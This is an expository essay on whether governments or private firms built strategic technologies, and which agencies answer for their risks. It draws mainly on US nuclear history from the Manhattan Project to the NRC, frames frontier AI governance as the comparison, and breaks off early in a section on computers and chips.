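# Government-built and privately built strategic technologies, and who owns their risks

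## Builders, buyers and the agencies that answer for risk

A strategic technology is one that can change a country's military or economic standing. The United States government built or bought some itself, including nuclear weapons, large rockets and the early computers. Firms built or spread others, such as strong encryption, biotechnology, social media and consumer drones. Today a few large companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. All of these technologies can do harm, and officials have had to ask of each one whose job it was to deal with that harm.

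On 24 October 2024 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, spoke about this difference at the National Defense University in Washington. He said that many of the technological leaps of the previous 80 years, including nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet, came out of public research, funding and procurement. In AI, by contrast, companies lead. He was announcing a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, in which the White House similarly credited national security institutions with pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. Sullivan thought it good that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training AI models, but he said the government had to be clear-eyed about the implications because it was both a steward and a user of the technology.

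He returned to the point in January 2025, with three days left in office, when he told the reporters of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI development, unlike that of atomic weapons, space and the internet, sits outside government and the system of security clearances. He said the state and the companies would need "a new model of relationship", but could not say whether that meant regulation with some government support or something more ambitious. In the summer of 2025, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called AI the first technology he could think of with such profound security uses that the government "really had very little to do with", and said that this made him uncomfortable. That claim went further than his earlier speech, in which he had acknowledged that the Defense Department and other agencies funded a large share of AI research in the twentieth century.

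Even when the danger is the same, it matters whether the government or a company builds a technology. The most practical reason is that an agency already has its own people in the building when it makes the technology itself, but needs a statute, a contract or the company's consent to examine a company's product. Biden's memorandum relied on consent. GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI* reported that he made the AI Safety Institute, an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the point of contact for voluntary testing of frontier models before and after their release.

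### Two definitions

The builder of a technology is whoever pays for it, designs it and controls how it is made. This can be a state body, a contractor working for a state body, or a firm spending its own money. Often one organisation does all three, but the roles can be split between organisations, and most of the disagreement about which technologies the government "built" is about those cases.

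The term "risk owner" comes from risk management. The International Organization for Standardization defined it in 2009 as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk", wording that appears in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry, part of a glossary for the drilling industry. For a technology that can harm the public the definition needs more detail. A risk owner here is an agency with a legal duty to deal with the technology's dangers, and it needs four powers to carry out that duty:

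- **To inspect:** the agency can enter premises, demand records and test the product, whether or not the builder agrees.
- **To set rules:** it can lay down requirements in advance, and the law binds the builder to them.
- **To stop:** it can halt an activity or withdraw permission, if necessary while people still dispute the facts.
- **To respond:** it has the staff and the authority to act once something has gone wrong.

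The agency's powers come with a duty to answer to Congress. When the agency fails, its head has to appear before a committee to explain, and the committee's members can change the agency's budget or the law that governs it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for managing the risks of American civil aviation, but that doesn't guarantee it will manage them well. It writes and enforces the rules, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, and can also take action against the certificates of pilots, mechanics and operators, according to the insurer Global Aerospace. Its inspectors visit airlines and factories. On 11 September 2001 it ordered all civil aircraft over the country to land. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and its leaders then had to explain to Congress how they had certified the aircraft and why they had not grounded it sooner.

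The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency of about 400 people, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and determines the probable cause. It also hears appeals from people whose certificates the FAA has acted against, and the U.S. Code (2011) requires it to report to Congress every year. The board can inspect, but it cannot write rules, impose fines or ground aircraft. Its main instrument is the recommendation. According to the FAA, the recipient does not have to carry out a recommendation, but must reply formally and say what it is doing or why it is doing nothing.

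The NTSB can recommend safety rules but cannot impose them. In 2018 it urged the FAA to require cockpit voice recorders that hold 25 hours of sound, on both new aircraft and those already flying. According to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, it repeated the request after a 2024 investigation at Kennedy airport in New York, where investigators again lacked cockpit audio because of limited recording capacity. There is a good reason for the NTSB's limited power, since Aero Corner points out that the investigator may have to criticise the regulators and is therefore independent of them. But the arrangement works only because the FAA exists to receive the recommendations. If a country had an investigator but no regulator, nobody would own the risk, however much the country learned about its accidents.

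### The range between state-built and private

Few technologies are purely public or purely private. The table lists five arrangements, from most public to most private, and shows what the government can do under each before Congress passes any law specific to the technology.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Example | What the government can already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned and government-run | Federal employees | The Naval Research Laboratory | Whatever an owner and employer can do |
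| Government-owned and contractor-run | A firm or university, in a government facility | The wartime plutonium works at Hanford, which DuPont ran | Use its title to the plant and material, and the terms of the contract |
| Built by a firm for a state buyer | A firm, to the state's order | Ford's B-24 bombers | Set specifications, check the product, refuse to pay |
| Publicly funded research that firms commercialise | University researchers, then companies | Genetic engineering | Attach conditions to grants, which lose their hold once private money takes over |
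| Privately funded throughout | A firm | Facebook | Apply the law that covers any business |

Even the Manhattan Project, the wartime state programme that built the atomic bomb, depended on companies. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025), who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argue for closer cooperation between government and industry by pointing out that DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler all took part in the project and profited from it. But a firm's name on a factory does not settle who the builder was, because DuPont did not decide what the plutonium was for or who else could have it.

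In the middle of the range, the government's position as a buyer matters. A sole buyer, who takes all or nearly all of a product, can dictate terms other than price, including safety terms, while a minor customer, who accounts for a small share of the firm's sales, can be refused the same terms even if the product is identical. A technology can move from one row of the table to another as its market grows, and several important technologies have done so.

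### Why people sort the same technologies differently

The internet is the clearest example of the difficulty. Sullivan puts it among the technologies that the government shaped. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, treats the early internet as perhaps the best case of a public-private partnership under private leadership. The two agree about the funding, and Vermeer records that the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the first research contracts and that the government was a key early customer. But Sullivan classifies the internet by who paid for it, while Vermeer gives more weight to who made the decisions. On his account, officials mostly left the design and the standards to the people doing the work.

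Strong encryption could reasonably be called a state technology, a product of publicly funded research or a commercial technology, depending on the period. Before the 1970s, Vermeer writes, the Defense Department made and used encryption products, and nobody else had much use for them. Then academics with grants from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Companies needed this kind of encryption for banking and online trade.

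Vermeer also groups genetic engineering with AI as a field in which private actors lead development. That fairly describes the later industry, but the science began in university laboratories, notably at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, with help from federal research grants. Conversely, Sullivan lists personal computing among technologies with public origins, as do Buchanan and Collins, although most buyers of a personal computer in the 1980s would have named Apple or IBM as its builder.

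AI would count as a public technology if early government funding were enough to make it one. Buchanan and Collins say that it has roots in government-funded science and still benefits from government-supported research, but they call the work of scaling it up essentially private. Sullivan's contrast therefore holds only if it rests on something like who was paying for, designing and controlling a technology when its danger became serious enough for someone in government to take it on, rather than on the technology's origins. The answer is the Army for the atomic bomb and a handful of companies for frontier AI. For the internet and biotechnology, it depends on the danger in question, because the risks of a laboratory experiment and those of a product on sale arose at different times and under different builders.

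### The claim and the reasoning behind it

Sullivan left open how private leadership affects the handling of risk. A more definite claim, which the history of these technologies can test, is that an agency that builds a technology for the state also becomes responsible for its dangers, whereas responsibility for a privately built technology either falls to nobody or is divided by use. Under division by use, each existing agency covers the uses in its field, and none covers the technology as a whole. The medical device regulator would oversee software that reads X-rays, and the securities regulator would oversee software that trades shares. Even if both programs ran on the same underlying model, neither regulator would be responsible for examining that model for other dangers.

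The case for the first half rests on four things that a building agency has and an outside regulator has to acquire.

The first is a budget. An agency that builds something has to ask Congress for the money, usually every year, and the members who approve the spending can ask about accidents at the same hearing. The appropriation can also pay for safety staff. A company funded by investors does not have to ask Congress for money. Private funding spares the taxpayer, as Sullivan remarked, but it also leaves Congress without a regular occasion to question the spending.

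Expertise works in a similar way. People who have designed a reactor or a rocket know a good deal about how it fails, and the government can call on them if they work for it or its contractor. Buchanan and Collins fear the reverse in AI, with officials making consequential decisions about a technology that "government is not inventing and about which it knows worryingly little". As a small example, Sullivan said on The Cognitive Revolution that he had become an avid user of AI tools since leaving office, but had used them much less as national security adviser, when he was working on AI policy every day. He blamed the slow adoption on government culture and legal problems, particularly with classified systems.

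When a technology is classified, only an agency whose staff hold the right clearances can supervise it, and in the early years that agency is likely to be the one building it. The clearance system also gives the state a say in who works on the technology and what they may publish, whereas AI companies can set their own rules on both. Buchanan and Collins suspect that these companies' technical secrets are much less well defended than those of the atomic and space ages, simply because the government has had so little to do with developing AI.

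Legal title is ownership in the ordinary sense. According to Vermeer, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of the related technical information. The Act also barred the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. An owner can keep others away from its property by refusing to hand it over, without needing a licensing law. When a company owns the material, or the model, the government needs legal grounds to interfere, and the company can contest those grounds in court.

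The second half of the claim follows from how Congress usually assigns work. It sets up agencies for particular fields, such as medicines, aircraft, securities or broadcasting, and each agency's statute defines the products and conduct it covers. A new commercial technology reaches the market before anyone has written a statute for it. Existing agencies can act on the uses that fall within their remit, but no agency is responsible for the remaining dangers until Congress legislates. This gap arises without anyone planning it if Congress does nothing, though firms may prefer it, since a single agency with power over the whole technology could also stop it.

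A state-built technology whose builder never had to answer for the harm would count against the claim, and so would a privately built one with a single agency holding all four powers. Civil aviation already comes close to the second case, because private firms build the airliners and the FAA answers for their safety. Other traits might also explain the pattern. Vermeer compares his technologies by their risks, their military uses, the cost of entering the field and the presence of physical assets that a government can control, but not by who built them. The claim can therefore describe a tendency at most, and what looks like the builder's effect may be due to another trait, such as the presence of a controllable material like uranium.

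## Nuclear energy: the state monopoly of 1946 and its opening to firms

The United States Army built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and in 1946 Congress made one civilian agency the owner of nearly everything needed to build more. Private companies could not own power reactors until 1954, or the fuel inside them until 1964. The government therefore dealt with much the same dangers first as a builder and later as a licensor, whose permission private parties needed before they could build or operate a reactor.

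Bombs and reactors both depend on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. The two materials that mattered in the 1940s were uranium enriched in the isotope 235 and plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. Both took enormous factories to make, and they are the clearest example of a physical choke point, a scarce material or facility that anyone using a technology needs.

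### A state project run by companies

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project on 17 September 1942 and immediately began recruiting companies. The Nuclear Museum lists Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, DuPont, General Electric and Westinghouse among the dozens of firms whose executives he approached. Union Carbide ran one of the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, until General Electric replaced it in 1946. The government owned these plants, and the companies supplied the managers and workers.

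DuPont's contract put nearly all of the financial risk on the government. The company knew how to build large plants fast, but it had no experience of chain reactions, and its officials told Groves in November 1942 that they could find no assurance of success. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* gives the terms on which the company accepted. DuPont took a fee of only one dollar on top of its costs, because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War and it feared they would do so again. The government received all patent rights and in return indemnified the company against any losses or liabilities. DuPont also insisted on complete control of the work, which suited Groves because it relieved him of much of the coordination.

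That control did not extend to public safety. DuPont officials proposed a practice evacuation at Hanford, but Groves refused, saying it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project". The episode appears in *What We Now Know*, a chapter from the final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994. DuPont had the engineers, but the Army held the title, carried the liability and decided what the neighbours could know, so for questions of responsibility the state was the builder.

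DuPont asked to leave as soon as the war ended. When the government wanted new plutonium reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, in 1950, the company's president insisted on a letter from President Harry Truman confirming that national security required them. DuPont then ran the site until 1989.

### Soldiers or civilians

In 1945 Congress had to decide who would take over the plants. The May-Johnson bill, introduced that October, would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control over all forms of atomic energy. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) reports that breaches of secrecy would have carried up to ten years in prison. Truman at first urged Congress to pass the bill quickly. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, Groves testified for it alongside Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two leading administrators of wartime science. They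 argued that only government control could prevent misuse. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable. According to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, many of the scientists at Oak Ridge did not, because it kept the military in control of nuclear research and they wanted to exchange results freely again.

Truman withdrew his support, and on 20 December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute that gave control to civilians. Groves disliked its security provisions, the small part it left for the military, and civilian custody of the weapons. He also thought that a part-time commission would attract more eminent members. The Senate still approved the bill on 1 June 1946, according to *The Manhattan Project*. But Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military board alongside the commission, and the Nuclear Museum traces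 the Military Liaison Committee in the final law to that amendment. If the committee objected to something the commission did, it could appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president.

Neither side wanted firms to own the bomb's materials. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon* of 1 February 1946, Truman (1946) wrote that the government must be the exclusive owner and producer of fissionable materials. He thought the drawbacks of monopoly "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else own or make them. His argument rested on what the materials could do, so it would have applied equally if DuPont had paid for Hanford itself. It is therefore hard to explain the monopoly solely by who built the plants. But public ownership was far easier to arrange because the Army already had the plants. Congress only had to tell the president to transfer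 them, and there was no powerful private owner to buy out or fight in court.

### What the Act of 1946 gave to one agency

Congress opened the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* by admitting that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that any law would need revision. Truman signed the act on 1 August. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's property on 1 January 1947. The president appointed its five full-time members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

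The Act's central provision gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material, including any that a private laboratory might later produce, for which it would pay compensation. The AEC also became the sole owner of the plants that made such material, except for research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It could lend material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who failed to observe its safety standards. Private parties could own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it had been mined.

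Firms could in principle apply for licences to use atomic energy. Before granting one, the AEC had to send the president a report on the social, economic and international effects of the proposed use, then wait until the report had been before Congress for ninety days of its session. A less conspicuous but more important clause barred licences for any activity that produced fissionable material along the way, except in research. A reactor running on uranium inevitably makes plutonium, so no company could own a nuclear power station.

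Congress defined "restricted data" by subject. The term covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. A physicist's new calculation could therefore be secret before any official had seen it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate people before they could have access to restricted data. The penalties went well beyond the prison terms in the May-Johnson bill. A court could sentence someone to death, if the jury recommended it, for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

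The patent rules also restricted private entry into the field. Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the AEC, usually within sixty days. Patents on civilian uses remained legal, but the AEC could license others to use an invention it judged essential, for a royalty.

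The Atomic Energy Commission had the powers of a risk owner. Its contractors had to accept frequent inspections and obey its safety regulations. It could also revoke licences, ask a court to halt a violation, and set standards to protect health and prevent explosions.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) answered to an unusually strong congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, its own expert staff and the power to compel testimony. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". No comparable committee oversaw aircraft or medicines. But the committee's members often received information they could not share with the public, and Congress could let the AEC account for part of its spending simply by certifying that it had spent the money.

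The Act's prohibitions and licensing rules did not apply to the AEC itself, because they covered any "person", a word that Congress defined to include other federal agencies but not the Commission. The AEC therefore needed no licence to run a reactor or release gas from a chimney. It had a duty to set safety standards, but it also had an interest in production.

### Hanford under its new owner

The AEC started well at Hanford by reducing releases of radioactive iodine. The plant released the iodine into the air when it dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium. ACHRE calculated that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of it between 1944 and 1947 (a curie is 37 billion disintegrations per second). When the AEC took over, an advisory panel told it that the degree of risk justified in wartime was no longer appropriate. The operators let the fuel cool for longer before dissolving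 it, so that more of the iodine decayed, and in 1948 they began to fit equipment that removed iodine from the exhaust. By 1949 daily emissions were a thousandth of their wartime highs. The AEC made these changes without a new statute or a lawsuit, as one would expect of an owner with its own experts.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Air Force wanted to learn to detect Soviet plutonium plants by their gases. Hanford had become too clean to serve as a test target, because aircraft could not detect its emissions from more than two miles away. On the night of 2–3 December 1949, the AEC and the Air Force deliberately raised Hanford's emissions in an experiment known as the Green Run, after the "green", or barely cooled, fuel.

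Workers dissolved the fuel after 16 days of cooling instead of the usual 90 or more, with the exhaust scrubbers switched off. Radioactive iodine decays by half every eight days, so about a quarter remained, compared with roughly one part in 2,400 after 90 days. According to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, the stack released about 27,800 curies, of which 7,800 were iodine and the rest less hazardous xenon. The iodine release was about twice the planned amount, and a later recalculation raised the estimate to 11,000 curies. The weather changed, and the plume stayed over the area for days. Iodine in animals' thyroid glands reached about 80 times Hanford's limit.

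People living nearby did not learn of the release until 1986. No official appears to have estimated the doses residents might have received, and GAO noted that no regulatory limit on such emissions existed at the time. It is also unclear who made the decision. One of the two contractor officials responsible recalled that contractor staff judged the weather acceptable. The other recalled that the AEC did not want to proceed and that the Air Force overruled it.

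The Green Run released about 1 percent as much iodine as Hanford had released in 1945–47, and ACHRE judged its effects on public health quite limited. That was partly luck, because the planners did not know that children absorb most of their iodine from the milk of cows on contaminated pasture. Herbert Parker, who managed Hanford, reported a "negligible" risk to personnel and added that his radiation safety staff would resist a repetition. Those staff, who worked for the contractor, were the closest thing to a regulator that the people downwind had.

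Secrecy also weakened accountability for harm. In 1954 Parker warned that part of the Columbia River might have to close to public fishing. Hanford published no figures and gave no warning for many years, to avoid bad publicity and because the figures would have helped an enemy estimate plutonium output. From 1990 onwards, residents sued DuPont, General Electric and the other contractors, and the Energy Department paid the companies' legal bills under old promises to indemnify them. The litigation took about 25 years. Congress has never included Hanford's neighbours in its scheme for radiation victims.

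### Fallout from the tests

The AEC began testing bombs in Nevada in January 1951, where people could see the explosions. Its officials chose the dates, monitored the fallout and told people in nearby towns that they were safe. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests had given the average American a thyroid dose of about 2 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Children who drank milk in the worst-affected areas received many times more. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force. Fallout landed on Rongelap atoll, and many islanders had radiation sickness by the time the Americans evacuated them about two days later.

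The courts gave people in Nevada and Utah little help. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent towards ten of the 24 people whose cases he tried, because it had failed to monitor the fallout and warn them properly. An appeals court reversed him in 1987, holding that the conduct of the tests involved policy judgments, for which citizens cannot sue the United States. A private company that scattered fallout over a town could not have used that defence. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada site and developed certain cancers. The programme lapsed in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, doubled the payment to $100,000 and extended coverage to more of the western states, including the area around the first bomb test in New Mexico.

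### The miners the AEC would not protect

The AEC's most serious failure was in the uranium mines, which it considered outside its job. In 1948 it promised to buy all domestic ore at a guaranteed price. Prospectors and companies opened hundreds of mines where Arizona, New Mexico, Utah and Colorado meet, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, worked in them. The miners breathed radon, a radioactive gas that uranium gives off. Physicians had known since 1879 that miners in the Ore Mountains of Central Europe died of lung cancer, and the first measurements in the American mines showed higher radon levels than in the European ones.

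ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners* compares the AEC's handling of uranium mines with its handling of beryllium, a toxic metal it also needed for bombs. Workers and neighbours of beryllium plants were dying, and newspapers reported it. In June 1948 the AEC set a tentative exposure limit, and its New York office required every plant processing beryllium for the AEC to comply. By September 1949 beryllium had killed at least 27 people at plants with AEC contracts. The New York office kept enforcing the limits, although the AEC's own medical division wanted to leave the matter to the states. Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist in that office, recommended the same approach for the mines, with health requirements written into the uranium purchase contracts. Headquarters refused, saying that the Act gave it no authority over mine safety, and then moved uranium buying to Washington. Eisenbud recalled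 that the New York director and many of his staff resigned over the move.

The text of the Act partly supported the AEC's position. The AEC's power to set safety standards covered fissionable and byproduct materials. Ore was "source material", which Congress had made subject to licensing only after it was removed from the ground. The AEC's general counsel repeated in 1959 that nothing in the legislative history suggested Congress had meant the agency to regulate mining. But the beryllium limits had not depended on a licensing power. The AEC was in effect the sole buyer of uranium and could have made ventilation a condition of purchase. Eisenbud told an AEC advisory committee in 1956 that if the price did not cover ventilation, the AEC should change it.

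The AEC's actions in its own mines make its inaction elsewhere harder to defend. From July 1959 it sent inspectors to the mines it owned and leased to operators, and closed unsafe sections until the operators had fixed them. Radon levels there fell sharply within ten months. The AEC left enforcement in privately owned mines to the states. New Mexico began enforcing standards in 1958, Colorado and Utah did not do so seriously until the 1960s, and Arizona did little but take air samples.

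The Public Health Service, the federal body that studied the miners, had no right to enter a private mine. Its researchers gained access by promising the owners that they would not alarm the men. They examined miners for years without telling them what the measurements meant. They did not give them a pamphlet on radon until 1959, and it mentioned lung cancer but not how likely it was. In 1967 the Secretary of Labor set the first enforceable federal limit under a law on government contracts in force since 1936.

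By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer. About 75 such deaths would have been normal, so the excess was about one man in twelve. A group of miners sued in 1979 and lost in 1984. The judge in *Begay v. United States* held that the government was immune, though he wrote that the miners' situation "cries for redress". The Act of 1990 gave $100,000 to miners with lung cancer or certain other lung diseases if they could document their exposure, which was difficult for Navajo families who often had no employment or marriage records.

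Accounts differ on what protecting miners would have cost. A Colorado mining official said in 1960 that a proposed radon limit would force 98 percent of mines to suspend work, while ACHRE concluded that ventilation was relatively inexpensive and that the government had faced no credible barrier to acting. Either way, responsibility for a state technology was split among the AEC, the Labor Department, the Public Health Service and four states, with none clearly in charge. Having the government build a technology does not prevent this kind of division. The AEC took responsibility for dangers in the plants it owned, with the failings already described, but treated dangers in the supply chain as someone else's responsibility, even where its purchases kept the whole industry in business.

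### Private reactors, capped liability and private fuel

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries in December 1953, and American utilities and manufacturers wanted to take part. Congress rewrote the 1946 Act the following August. The new law, *Public Law 703* (1954), or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, let companies build, own and operate reactors under AEC licences. An applicant needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. The AEC could modify or revoke the licence, and its decisions were open to hearings and judicial review. The government kept title to the fuel and leased it out.

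The opening was still modest. In the mid-1950s, states largely controlled the risky technologies. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that critics of comparisons with today's industry-led AI often raise this difference. At Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, the AEC owned the reactor and the local utility owned the turbine. The station began supplying electricity in December 1957.

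A bad enough accident could bankrupt a private owner, a risk the government had never faced as owner. In March 1957, the AEC's Brookhaven laboratory published an estimate that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers had pooled their resources and could offer $60 million of cover per plant. Manufacturers and utilities told Congress that they would not go ahead on those terms.

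Under the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, a reactor's owner had to buy all the private insurance available, which paid the first $60 million of damages to the public. The government would pay up to $500 million more. Liability was capped at the total of $560 million, and victims with further losses would be compensated only if Congress chose to help. This is the standard form of indemnification, in which the government promises to pay damages above the sum that a private operator must insure. Congress later adapted it for commercial rocket launches. The act gave companies building for profit protection similar to that in DuPont's wartime contract, which had covered one company working to the government's order.

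Supporters argued that a new industry could not start without the scheme and that victims would at least have a guaranteed source of money. Critics called it a subsidy and said that capping owners' losses gave them less reason to be careful. The objection about care has some force, but an owner still stands to lose the plant, which costs billions of dollars. In 1975 Congress began to move the cost of the upper layer to the industry. If a serious accident happens at any large reactor, the owners of all large reactors must now contribute, and the insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065. The government still indemnifies the contractors that run its own nuclear sites.

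Fuel was the last of the main assets to pass into private hands. A law of August 1964 allowed companies to own enriched uranium and plutonium under licence and set 1973 as the end of the AEC's leases. Utilities could buy their own uranium and pay the AEC to enrich it, so they still depended on the government's enrichment plants after it had given up title to the fuel. The AEC also continued to license everyone who held the material, as Congress had made licensing the main means of control in place of ownership.

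### One agency becomes two

The Act of 1954 required the AEC both to promote civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. Within two years these duties conflicted. In June 1956 the AEC's panel of outside safety experts advised that there was too little information to be sure that Fermi 1, a fast reactor proposed near Detroit, would be safe to operate. The AEC withheld the panel's letter from the public and issued the construction permit that August. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, was furious, and in the Price-Anderson Act Congress gave the panel a permanent legal basis and required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on reactor applications. A trade union challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but the public was not harmed.

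The AEC separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, but both still answered to the same five commissioners. By the early 1970s utilities were ordering reactors many times larger than the first ones. At long public hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973, critics got the AEC's own experts to testify that they doubted the rules their agency was defending. The oil crisis of 1973 gave the government another reason to reorganise, since it wanted an agency to develop every kind of energy.

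Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over the licensing and inspection of private reactors and materials. A new development agency took over the laboratories, reactor research and weapons plants, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress abolished the Joint Committee the same year and divided its work among ordinary committees.

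The NRC has the powers of a risk owner over an industry of private builders, which counts against the idea that a privately built technology never gets a single responsible agency. But Congress formed the NRC from part of the former state builder, rather than creating a new agency to deal with an established private industry. The state builder had licensing powers before the first commercial reactor existed, so no company had ever been free to run one without permission.

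The division did not extend to the weapons plants, where the Department of Energy continued to set and enforce most of its own safety rules. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee the plants, but the board, like air accident investigators, can only make recommendations. Contractors still operate the plants, but the state has always owned the weapons. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that the Act of 1954 left the rules on the manufacture and custody of weapons largely unchanged, though the armed forces obtained custody of nearly the whole stockpile from Eisenhower's presidency onwards.

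### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. The National Park Service contrasts the roughly 15 curies released there with about 8,000 in the Green Run. The comparison holds only for iodine. The plant also vented millions of curies of less harmful gases, but the average dose to the two million people nearby was about one millirem, less than a chest X-ray gives. A resident of Walla Walla, near Hanford, pointed out that people had evacuated in Pennsylvania, while nobody had told his town about the Green Run.

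A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny reported that October. It blamed the utility, the manufacturer and the operators' training. It criticized the NRC just as strongly, saying the agency was too absorbed in licensing to pay proper attention to plants already running, and recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Jimmy Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more authority, especially in an emergency.

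After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year. It then required better control rooms and training, stationed more inspectors permanently at the plants, and allowed plants to operate only if they had approved evacuation plans. Companies set up an institute to inspect one another, since an accident at any plant could ruin all of them. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the Price-Anderson Act's limits. The commission that investigated the accident published its report within seven months, whereas the government took almost four decades to disclose the Green Run, its 1949 release of radioactive material at Hanford.

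### The orders of May 2025

Since then, critics have mostly complained that the NRC is too slow. Companies cancelled many reactors after 1979, partly because demand for electricity had slowed and construction costs had risen sharply, but the industry also blamed the growing number of safety requirements. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

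President Donald Trump went much further. In one executive order on 23 May 2025, he told the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and to finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. He wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. In June he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. By statute, a president may remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same protection AEC members had in 1946.

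Reviews have become faster. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, plans to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of the reactor in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application, and the commission approved construction in March 2026. Supporters see this as proof that the old timetable was needlessly long. Critics, including former NRC chairs, fear that a regulator whose members can lose their jobs for displeasing the president will find it hard to reject applications.

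Another of the May orders removed some reactors from NRC licensing. It told the Energy Department to approve at least three privately built test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the aim of starting chain reactions in them by 4 July 2026. That August the department chose 11 projects from ten companies. The companies pay for the reactors, and the department authorises them under its own safety rules. NPR reported in January 2026 that officials had cut hundreds of pages from those rules and shared the new versions with the companies before the public could see them. The NRC is to offer a faster route to a commercial licence for designs that the department has tested. The department is responsible both for making the programme succeed and for judging whether these reactors are safe, a combination of roles that Congress ended when it abolished the AEC.

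## Computers and chips: how the government went from sole buyer to minor customer

The United States government paid for the first computers and bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, but companies soon held the designs and the factories, and the government never owned computing as it owned uranium. Its influence came from its purchases and shrank as other customers arrived.

In 1943 the Army wanted artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them, so it paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, an electronic machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. British codebreakers also had electronic machines by 1944, so Matthew Hersch, a historian of science at Harvard, overstated the case when he told Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) that without American government support "the digital electronic computer would not exist". The early money in the United States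 was certainly public, and according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), government funding accounted for about three-quarters of the computing field before 1960. ENIAC's first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories remained demanding customers. When the laboratory at Livermore, California, ordered a supercomputer in 1955, its specification forced bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes.

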